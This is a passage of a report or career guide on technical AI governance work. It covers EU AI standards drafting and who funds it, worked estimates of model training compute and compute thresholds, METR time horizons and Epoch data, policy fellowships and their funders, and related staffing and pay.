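A third role is the convenor, who leads a drafting group and must find wording its members can accept. The listing for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) names Christian Grafenauer, a German specialist, as convenor for EN 18286. He is a fellow of StandICT, an EU-funded programme that supports European experts in digital standards work. These fellowships help with the cost of taking part but are not permanent jobs.

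The EU also funds four organisations to represent groups that could not otherwise afford to attend. The Commission's figures are annual averages for all of these organisations' standards work, not only their work on AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grants a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group behind EN 18286 |
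| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the group on inclusiveness |

If an employee costs €100,000 a year, the trade unions' grant pays for fewer than four people, who have to cover every subject from machinery to AI. Charities pay for a few more posts. For example, SaferAI, a French nonprofit concerned with severe risks from AI, has contributed to JTC 21's drafts. Very few employers offer jobs devoted entirely to standards work in the public interest.

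### Whether large companies dominate

*Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports on a study of 143 members of JTC 21 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group found that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, 16 per cent came from universities and 9 per cent came from civil society. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee.

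The two results could differ because of how each counted consultants. A self-employed consultant might appear as "independent" in the questionnaire and as a business interest in the campaigners' count. The questionnaire also depended on who chose to answer. Outsiders cannot easily check which result is right, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Even an accurate headcount would not measure influence, since an expert whose employer pays for two days a week can draft far more text than one who attends in the evenings.

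In its defence, the Commission argues that standards need technical expertise from industry, and that the companies which have to follow them should help write them. It also argues that its usual conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI providers altogether. These are good reasons to let companies take part, but weak reasons to keep their experts' affiliations private. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency in how these organisations develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

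CEN and CENELEC reply that they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, including with a website and a newsletter, and that anyone can comment during an enquiry. Consumer representatives also had some influence. ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But by the time of an enquiry, the working group has already chosen the structure and main definitions, so outsiders can change the wording more easily than the approach.

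### Faster ways to write rules

The need for consensus creates another problem for the most advanced models, because a developer can release several generations of a model in the time it takes to write one standard. A standard that named particular hacking tests could be out of date before it was published. Standards for management procedures are less affected, since a rule that developers must set a limit before they test a model stays useful when the tests change.

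For general-purpose models, the EU therefore began with a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, which started in autumn 2024, around when the work item for EN 18286 was approved. They finished in July 2025, before EN 18286 had reached its public enquiry. The code was faster partly because national bodies did not have to vote on it. It also has less legal force. The Commission has endorsed it as a way to show compliance, but only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity.

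Codes of practice also need people to make them precise. One commitment in the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed what this meant, compared it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provided a detailed checklist. Writing such a checklist takes much the same skill as drafting a standard, but doesn't require working through a committee.

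The United States relies more on voluntary guidance from NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, gives companies a method for finding, measuring and managing risks. NIST's own staff write such documents after public consultation, so a job there offers more direct control over a text than a seat on a committee. In 2025 NIST began a pilot to prepare early "zero drafts" for standards committees to start from.

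The next American text, a set of minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls, is due by 31 January 2027. The president's AI task force set that deadline in a White House timetable that also covers outside auditors, but in early December it was unclear who was drafting the standards. The drafters have about eight weeks from the announcement, whereas EN 18286 took 21 months from approval as a work item to adoption. They will probably have to borrow heavily from existing documents, and people who already know NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 could help them most.

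## Estimating AI trends for policy use

To judge whether SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations still makes sense, California's officials need to know how much computation went into today's models and how many models will exceed it in the next few years. Most leading developers keep such figures secret, so trend analysts estimate them from whatever data exist, work out how wrong the estimates could be, and explain what they mean for the threshold.

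### From a model's size to its training compute

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a language model called Kimi K2 in July 2025. Suppose an EU official wants to know whether its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Moonshot's technical report gives the two figures an analyst needs. The company trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the model has about 1 trillion parameters (another word for weights) but uses only about 32 billion of them on any one token. The usual estimate is:

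training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training K2 therefore took 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰ active parameters) × (1.55 × 10¹³ tokens), or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a third of the threshold. An analyst who used all 1 trillion parameters by mistake would get 9.3 × 10²⁵, more than nine times the threshold, and the official might ask Moonshot for safety documents it didn't owe.

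The formula covers only pretraining. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also count reinforcement learning and much of the computation used to produce artificial training text. Moonshot didn't publish totals for these, but an analyst can plug in high guesses. If reinforcement learning took as much computation as pretraining, it would add 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a model of K2's size had written all the training text, at two operations per active parameter per token, that would add 10²⁴. The total would be about 7 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold, so the official can act without knowing the exact figure.

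### Checking the answer against the hardware

A second method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves, often 30 to 50 per cent. Chips spend the rest of their time waiting for data or for each other.

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for an analyst to try both methods. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reported 2.79 million chip-hours would give 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP if every H800 had run at its peak 16-bit speed. The two methods therefore agree if utilisation was about 33 per cent, which is plausible. If they had agreed only at 5 or 90 per cent, the analyst would suspect that the company had left out some tokens or some chips, respectively.

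The hardware method can also mislead. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. An analyst who combined that peak with a standard guess of 40 per cent utilisation would get about 8 × 10²⁴, more than double the first estimate. DeepSeek supplied all the figures, so their agreement shows only that its account is consistent.

The Commission's guidelines accept both methods and allow a margin of error of 30 per cent, so a provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The choice of what to count can matter as much as this margin, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for making that choice consistently across companies and countries.

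### When the company publishes nothing

The leading American developers usually don't disclose token counts, parameter counts or chip-hours, so analysts estimate training compute from prices, power contracts and chip purchases. Analysts got a rare chance to check their estimates when Kaplan disclosed that most of 2026's Claude models had stayed below 10²⁶ operations and added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

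The forecaster Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, estimated the training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, based partly on the profit Anthropic probably makes on running them. He publicly revised his figures within hours.

| Assumption about Opus 4 models | Before the disclosure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
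| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁵ |

Nesov's original arithmetic was correct, but his assumptions were off, and two fairly modest changes to them cut the result to about a quarter. Analysts usually assume that a larger model also trains on more text, so the number of parameters enters the calculation twice, which magnifies any error in it. The new estimates are still guesses, because Anthropic gave no figure for any particular model.

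An analyst who reports only the uncertainty in chip speeds and utilisation will sound much too sure about a secret model. Publishing each assumption separately, as Nesov did, is better because everyone can see which one was wrong when a company discloses something.

### What the correction does to compute thresholds

A fixed threshold covers less capable models each year because developers are falling behind the leaders, and it misses more capable ones because developers are also becoming more efficient.

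*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and about 3 × 10²⁴ the year after, roughly what K2 took. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, as Anthropic proposes, would offset only about 15 months of such progress. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above 10²⁶.

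Lowering the threshold also adds to regulators' workload. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Anthropic advises the opposite, but each approach makes sense for a different purpose, since raising the threshold keeps the workload manageable and lowering it catches models that are capable for their size.

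Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover 14 to 16 models each year. But a regulator can't apply it without knowing the size of the largest run, and Kaplan's correction suggests that outsiders may not know it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute as a first filter to decide which models to evaluate, and adding other measures as the technology changed. This approach is still sensible, but it has a new weakness, because a capable model can fall below the threshold and never be evaluated. Regulators can partly address this by looking at companies as well as models. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and reinforcement learning use so much of it. The total number of chips a developer controls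 may therefore remain informative even after the size of a single training run no longer is.

### Measuring ability directly

If compute is a poor proxy, a rule could refer to ability itself. The difficulty is that models soon get nearly every question right on any one test. Ho and colleagues' method combines many tests into a single scale by fitting this curve to the published scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

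C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if enough other models took both tests. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. In late 2025 it found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

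The index has already been used in a policy debate. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace their work by limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied with figures from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, yet scored 137 on the index against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan also argued that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no commercial harm, since customers don't pay for low loss, whereas a model that does worse on tests of ability is usually a worse product.

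The evidence on loss is still unsettled. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR found OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, with no matching jump in capability scores. Researchers disagree on why.

### METR's time horizon

Ministers find an index score of 149 hard to picture. METR's time horizon instead expresses ability in hours of human work. METR pays experienced programmers and security specialists to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains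 that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time an agent can work alone.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 170 to 729. The same publication shows how much a forecast depends on where the analyst starts the trend:

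| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | about 19 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | about 37 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 92 hours |

The last column extends each trend from 320 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026 and forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. Two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative, because METR had estimated the newer Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The confidence interval for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours.

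The measure was running out of hard tasks, and since May METR has warned that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the work with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially but judgement lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

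Statisticians have found problems with the units too. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January set that take people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI developers than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

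The sharpest criticism is that extrapolated time horizons overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons at 80 per cent reliability with data on research tasks inside AI companies. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected, since METR's older tasks were self-contained and a computer could score them, and METR itself warns that most jobs are messier. How much the gap matters depends on the policy. A labour ministry would be unwise to plan around METR's time horizons, but a cybersecurity agency has better reason to use them, because a break-in either works or doesn't, and the attacker can keep trying.

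For either reader, the doubling time is the safer number to quote.

### Epoch AI and its databases

Epoch AI grew out of a group of researchers around Jaime Sevilla who read machine learning papers and recorded how much computation each model took. It now maintains public databases of AI models, data centres, chip sales, AI companies and polling on AI use. Its staff publish both short findings and long reports, including chip counts that inform export policy. In November 2026, for instance, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

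Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A monitoring scheme limited to those companies would therefore have missed most of the chips, although Epoch expects their share to grow. To estimate this, Epoch converted OpenAI's power capacity into chips, made a less certain estimate for Anthropic, and added the other leading developers.

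Epoch's independence has limits. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test, and Epoch acknowledged in early 2025 that it should have been more open about this. Its databases are easier to trust because outsiders can look up the sources and assumptions behind an entry and redo the calculation, rather than rely on Epoch's assurances.

Company disclosures may replace some of this estimation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on how it divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify these figures. If other companies follow, analysts will spend less time estimating undisclosed figures and more time checking published ones against the chips, power and spending visible from outside.

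### The same work inside government

AISI has early access to models, so it can track abilities that outsiders see late or not at all. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling about every eight months. Models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models is also trends research.

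The foresight analysts the EU's AI Office wants to hire would have plenty of work, because the Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold as technology develops and designate a model below it on other grounds.

Official documents already draw on the outside research. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of governments commissioned from scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, uses Epoch's data on training compute and METR's time horizons. The Commission's guidelines include both compute formulas in an annex for providers to follow, so an analyst's method can become part of the rules even when no law mentions the analyst.

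### From a dataset to a policy job

Estimating AI trends can lead to careers in policy, model evaluation and industry. In 2022 Sevilla and five co-authors published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, based on 123 notable systems. One co-author, Lennart Heim, went on to the Centre for the Governance of AI and then to RAND, where he worked on compute policy and export controls. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, founded Apollo Research, one of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI. A third, Tamay Besiroglu, left Epoch to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI.

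Others have gone into government for a time. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who co-wrote a 2022 study arguing that training costs couldn't keep growing at their earlier pace, has served as director for emerging technology on the US National Security Council staff. These people entered the field when it was tiny, and someone starting now will face more competition.

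Statistics is the most useful training. METR's curve, Epoch's index and Kumar and Manning's forecast all involve fitting a model to sparse data and reporting the range of uncertainty honestly. Epoch moved its index to a Bayesian method in November 2026 partly to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. Economics helps infer a model's size from its price, or a company's chips from its capital spending. Data engineering helps keep thousands of entries consistent when a company revises a specification. Forecasting experience teaches people to record a probability and revisit it later, as Cotra did.

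Programming skill alone is worth less than it was. AI wrote nearly all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, though a person wrote the text and helped devise the tests. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. For now, the scarce skills seem to be choosing the question and noticing when an answer is implausible.

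A public dataset is a good credential because an employer can check it, for example by following ten entries to their sources to see whether the applicant confused total with active parameters. Building one also requires no security clearance or access to a secret model. Iyngkarran Kumar was at the University of Edinburgh when he used Epoch's data for the forecast with Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and ErnestScribbler needed only what METR had already published. An applicant who estimated Claude's training compute before December 2026 and got it wrong could still make a strong case by publishing the old figure beside the new one and identifying the assumption that failed.

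## Advising legislators and ministers

A legislator who has to vote on a compute threshold will probably rely on staff to read the estimates in Epoch AI's databases, work out whether the draft law fits them, and explain any problem in a page or less. In 2015 only seven of about 3,500 congressional staffers had formal technical training, according to TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. TechCongress is one of several American nonprofits that now place engineers in these jobs.

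### One definition in New York's AI law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 to regulate only the largest AI developers, which it identified by their spending. Sludge's *AI lobbyists are flying congressional staffers around the country on luxury trips* (2026) describes the bill as covering large companies that spend more than $100 million on AI models. More precisely, the bill counted spending on the computing power used to train the most advanced models.

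An adviser reading a draft like this looks for terms that an official couldn't check, such as the cost of computing power. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour but $91 million at $1.30, so the same training run could fall on either side of the cost threshold. A law can prescribe a market price, but the state would still depend on the company to report the number of hours.

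The adviser then makes some phone calls. An engineer who buys computing power can explain how much prices vary, and the official who would enforce the law knows what records the state could obtain. After that, the adviser writes a note that the legislator can read between meetings. For the RAISE Act, it might have read:

> The bill covers developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for training. Outsiders can't check that figure, and it changes with the price of chip time. I suggest using annual revenue above $500 million instead. Revenue appears in company accounts, and California already uses this test. However, a well-funded start-up with few sales would escape the strictest duties. We need to decide before amendments close tonight.

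The final law does use revenue:

| Version | Who faces the strictest duties |
|---|---|
| Passed by the legislature in June 2025 | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models |
| In force from January 2027 | Developers that have trained a frontier model and, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue |

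Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated this change as part of a deal that brought the bill closer to California's SB 53, so politics probably mattered at least as much as the difficulty of checking costs.

Objections to new wording often arrive the same day. A supermarket chain's lobbyist might complain that the client has far more than $500 million in revenue and uses AI in every shop. The adviser can reply that the rule covers only companies that have also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A harder problem is that a start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, and so escape the revenue test. An honest adviser would admit this and suggest a fix, such as also covering developers that have raised more than $1 billion. Adding a revenue test also doesn't keep the 10²⁶ threshold up to date.

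### How little of the job is engineering

TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* warns applicants that they will advise on technology and won't build any products. Fellows mostly read bills, follow the news, meet interested groups and advise other staff. They rarely get a law passed during the fellowship.

Joel Burke, who worked at an AI start-up before he went to work in Congress, divides the job into research, meetings and support for the member. Some members have set procedures, and others text their staff for an opinion. Burke got amendments into the annual defence bill, but guesses he also sat through hundreds of hours of unnecessary meetings.

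Advisers' portfolios are also broad. Connor Sandagata has a degree in international relations and used machine learning to study public opinion for political campaigns. After his fellowship, Senator Cynthia Lummis hired him to cover AI, innovation, export controls and permits for data centres, according to TechCongress. Nobody is an expert in all these subjects, so an adviser has to know whom to call and how far to trust them. Burke found lobbyists useful, especially former congressional staff, because they know the legislative process and what businesses want. An adviser who relies on lobbyists still needs to ask someone with the opposite interest.

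Advisers have to judge which corrections to propose and when. A bill may contain ten technical mistakes, but a legislator will probably act on only one or two, so the adviser has to choose those that affect who the law covers or whether anyone can enforce it. In the House of Representatives, the Rules Committee can send a bill to the floor under a "closed rule", which allows no amendments, so the adviser needs to suggest changes before then.

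### Fellowships in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. TechCongress places people only in Congress, half with Democrats and half with Republicans. The fellowship terms below come mainly from Horizon's 2027 call for applications, published in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), and TechCongress' 2026 call.

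| | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others; a second term is possible | About 10 months early in a career, 12 in mid-career |
| Annual rate of pay | $78,000 (junior), $130,000 (standard) or at least $190,000 (senior) | $73,500 or $96,750 |
| Eligibility | Right to work in the United States | US citizens and some people brought to the country as children |
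| Experience | None needed for junior posts; typically 3 years or a doctorate for standard ones and 12 years for senior ones | 2 to 6 years, or a new graduate degree, for the early track; 8 years for mid-career |
| People in the 2026 cohort | 35 | 16 |
| What alumni do next | Over 90 per cent take full-time jobs in policy or government | About a third each go to government, to think tanks or civil society, and to industry |

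These are annual rates, so a junior Horizon fellow earns $39,000 in six months and an early-career TechCongress fellow about $61,000 in ten. Horizon adds $17,000 in place of benefits, and TechCongress pays up to $425 a month towards health insurance. Horizon's junior fellows can work only at think tanks, so a recent graduate who wants to advise a senator has to gain experience first.

The two programmes' results for alumni are more similar than they look, because TechCongress notes that those who go to industry usually take policy jobs there, and Horizon's 90 per cent could include people in similar jobs. Both programmes also report their own results. The share of alumni who become permanent congressional staff is a narrower measure but easier to interpret. TechCongress had placed just over 130 people by the end of 2025, and about a quarter of them (35) had taken such jobs.

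Neither call for applications gives an admission rate. Harris School of Public Policy (2026) reports that its new fellowship for graduates with quantitative training took 15 of nearly 800 applicants, or just under 2 per cent. The older programmes may be easier or harder to enter, but applicants would be wise to have another plan. Nearly everyone who is admitted finds a host.

TechCongress selects fellows more for their ability to explain technology than for technical brilliance. Applicants submit a policy memo, and reviewers score how well each applicant translates technical ideas before seeing any names (TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*). Of the 14 fellows in TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows*, eight studied computer science or electrical engineering, and only one is listed with a completed doctorate. The programme has also accepted journalists, geneticists and economists (Khan,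 *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*). Applications next open in summer 2027, for posts starting in January 2028.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older programme, which began in 1973 and covers all of science. Its fellows usually spend a year in Congress or a federal agency. They must be US citizens with a doctorate, although engineers can apply with a master's degree and three years' experience. This route suits researchers who already have a doctorate, but few people would find it worth starting one just to qualify.

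### Secondments and expert panels

Experts can also advise a government without giving up their current jobs. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university or nonprofit can lend someone to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more, and can keep paying their salary. The European Commission takes national civil servants on similar terms, with their home governments paying their salaries and the Commission adding a living allowance.

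Serving on the 60-member scientific panel that supports the EU's AI Office is a part-time role for established specialists. Members serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of AI providers. They can send the Office formal warnings about models and advise it on how to classify and test them. National authorities can also ask for their help and may have to pay a fee. The independence rule makes the panel a poor fit for engineers who work at AI companies, even though they may know the most about current models.

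### A senior career: Jade Leung

Jade Leung wrote her Oxford doctorate on how governments have dealt with earlier emerging technologies, then led work on governance at OpenAI. She later became AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, both full-time jobs, and left them in September 2026. According to the Cabinet Office, she then became AISI's vice-chair, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and a part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

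Her duties as the prime minister's adviser went well beyond testing models. The AI minister credited her with an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. An evaluations specialist who takes such a job also has to be ready to advise on electricity supply and foreign policy.

Few people can copy Leung's path, because she joined AISI while it was being built. But it shows that an adviser can gain authority by running a technical team. When a minister asked what a test result meant, she could ask the people who had done the test.

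### Who pays the fellows

In most of these programmes, someone other than the legislator pays the adviser's salary. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the findings, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, the three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had such a fellow working on AI or a related subject. A fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that these advisers would focus Congress on distant risks instead of rules that would restrict companies now.

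The dispute returned in 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Open Philanthropy had given Horizon its first $2.9 million. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow supported export controls at a House committee and another researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for advanced chips. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

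Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors hold a range of views, and that the host decides what a fellow works on. It also denies screening applicants for ideology. Some of its fellows have published criticism of the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

The Banks case is weak evidence of control by donors. His office would not discuss the fellow's role, and many Republicans who worry about China support chip controls for their own reasons. Congress also left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill that December. But donors can have influence without giving orders, because paying for 35 people who think AI risk is important makes it more likely that offices will hear about it, even if each fellow follows the host's instructions.

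Horizon's defence that it has many donors is hard to check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants totalling about $30 million for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, gave 39 per cent of that. Almost 60 per cent came through donor-advised funds, which pass on money for their clients. Public filings don't name those clients, so they don't show whether some of them are the same few people.

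Horizon has also funded other programmes. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia funded a group of AI fellows that AAAS sent to Congress in 2023. This is a more direct conflict of interest, since those companies would have to obey the resulting laws.

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is six times the total Grantable lists for Horizon over three years. One of those groups, Leading the Future, has targeted Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in his campaign for Congress. The comparison doesn't settle the complaint about fellows, because fellows, unlike advertisements, can suggest wording from inside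 an office.

This route remains open despite the criticism. The 2023 and 2025 reports both cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act as the legal basis for salaries paid by outside organisations. As a simple remedy, each office could publish who pays its fellows and what they work on, and the programmes could name the people behind their largest grants.

Politics may now affect fellows more than any ethics rule does. In September 2026 Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is behind much of this funding. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Yet two months earlier, Horizon's call had listed the same department as an employer of its alumni. Applicants can expect questions about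 who funds them, whatever their own views.

### Advisers who leave for AI companies

An adviser who hopes to work for an AI company next year has a reason to treat it leniently now. About a third of TechCongress fellows go on to industry, which suggests that this is a common next step. The programme asks fellows about past, present and future paid work and requires them to sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict, which catches those who already have a job offer but misses those who only hope for one.

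US law places few limits on congressional advisers who move to industry. Staff who earn at least 75 per cent of a member's salary may not lobby their former colleagues for a year after leaving. Members earn $174,000, so the threshold is $130,500, well above TechCongress' stipends. The ban covers only lobbying, so a former adviser can join a company immediately and explain to its lobbyists how the office works.

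Senior politicians also go to work for AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, on condition that he did not lobby the government for them. People who move from companies into government bring useful knowledge with them, as Leung did from OpenAI. A ban on all moves between the two would leave governments with advisers who have never seen how a company trains a model. Governments would lose less expertise if they required a paid waiting period before people could join a company whose case they had worked on.

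### Federal cuts

Permanent civil servants could make governments less dependent on borrowed experts, but the United States has been losing them. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, estimated in late 2025 that about 317,000 people had left the government that year and 68,000 had joined. The net loss was around a tenth of the workforce. In March 2025 the administration closed 18F, a team of fewer than 100 technologists who helped agencies build and buy software. A week earlier, 21 employees had resigned together from the former US Digital Service, which did similar work from the White House.

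These figures don't show how many of the people who left had advised on AI. 18F and the Digital Service mostly improved government websites and systems, so their loss weakened agencies' ability to judge technology more than their ability to write AI policy. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

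The experts who remain may also have less protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026) reported that early in 2026 OPM finalised a new job category for career staff whose work it considers "policy-influencing". OPM expected the category to cover about 50,000 posts, and the government can dismiss the people in them more easily. An engineer in one of these posts takes a greater risk by telling a political superior that a favoured rule won't work.

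The administration is also recruiting technologists for temporary jobs. In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to hire about 1,000 of them, mostly early in their careers, for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. The government pays these salaries, which are higher than most fellowships offer. But partner companies, including OpenAI and Google, can also nominate their own employees for a term, so an agency's AI advisers may be on leave from a company that sells AI.

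## Who hires outside government and what they ask for

Salaries for technical governance work outside government range from under $70,000 to just over $500,000 a year. In May 2026 the job board AI Safety Careers listed a post leading AI hardware work at Amodo Design, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, at £50,000 to £75,000. The highest figure is the top of the range in METR's August 2026 advert for an engineer to run tests on AI models, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. Both jobs involve helping outsiders check what AI companies are doing.

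The table compares these two posts with five others: *AI Policy Resident* (2026) at RAND, *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher* at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Research Fellow* (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Technical Governance Researcher* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and *Analyst (AI Policy)*, listed on the job site Talanto. Talanto doesn't name the company but describes it in almost the same words that Anthropic uses for itself.

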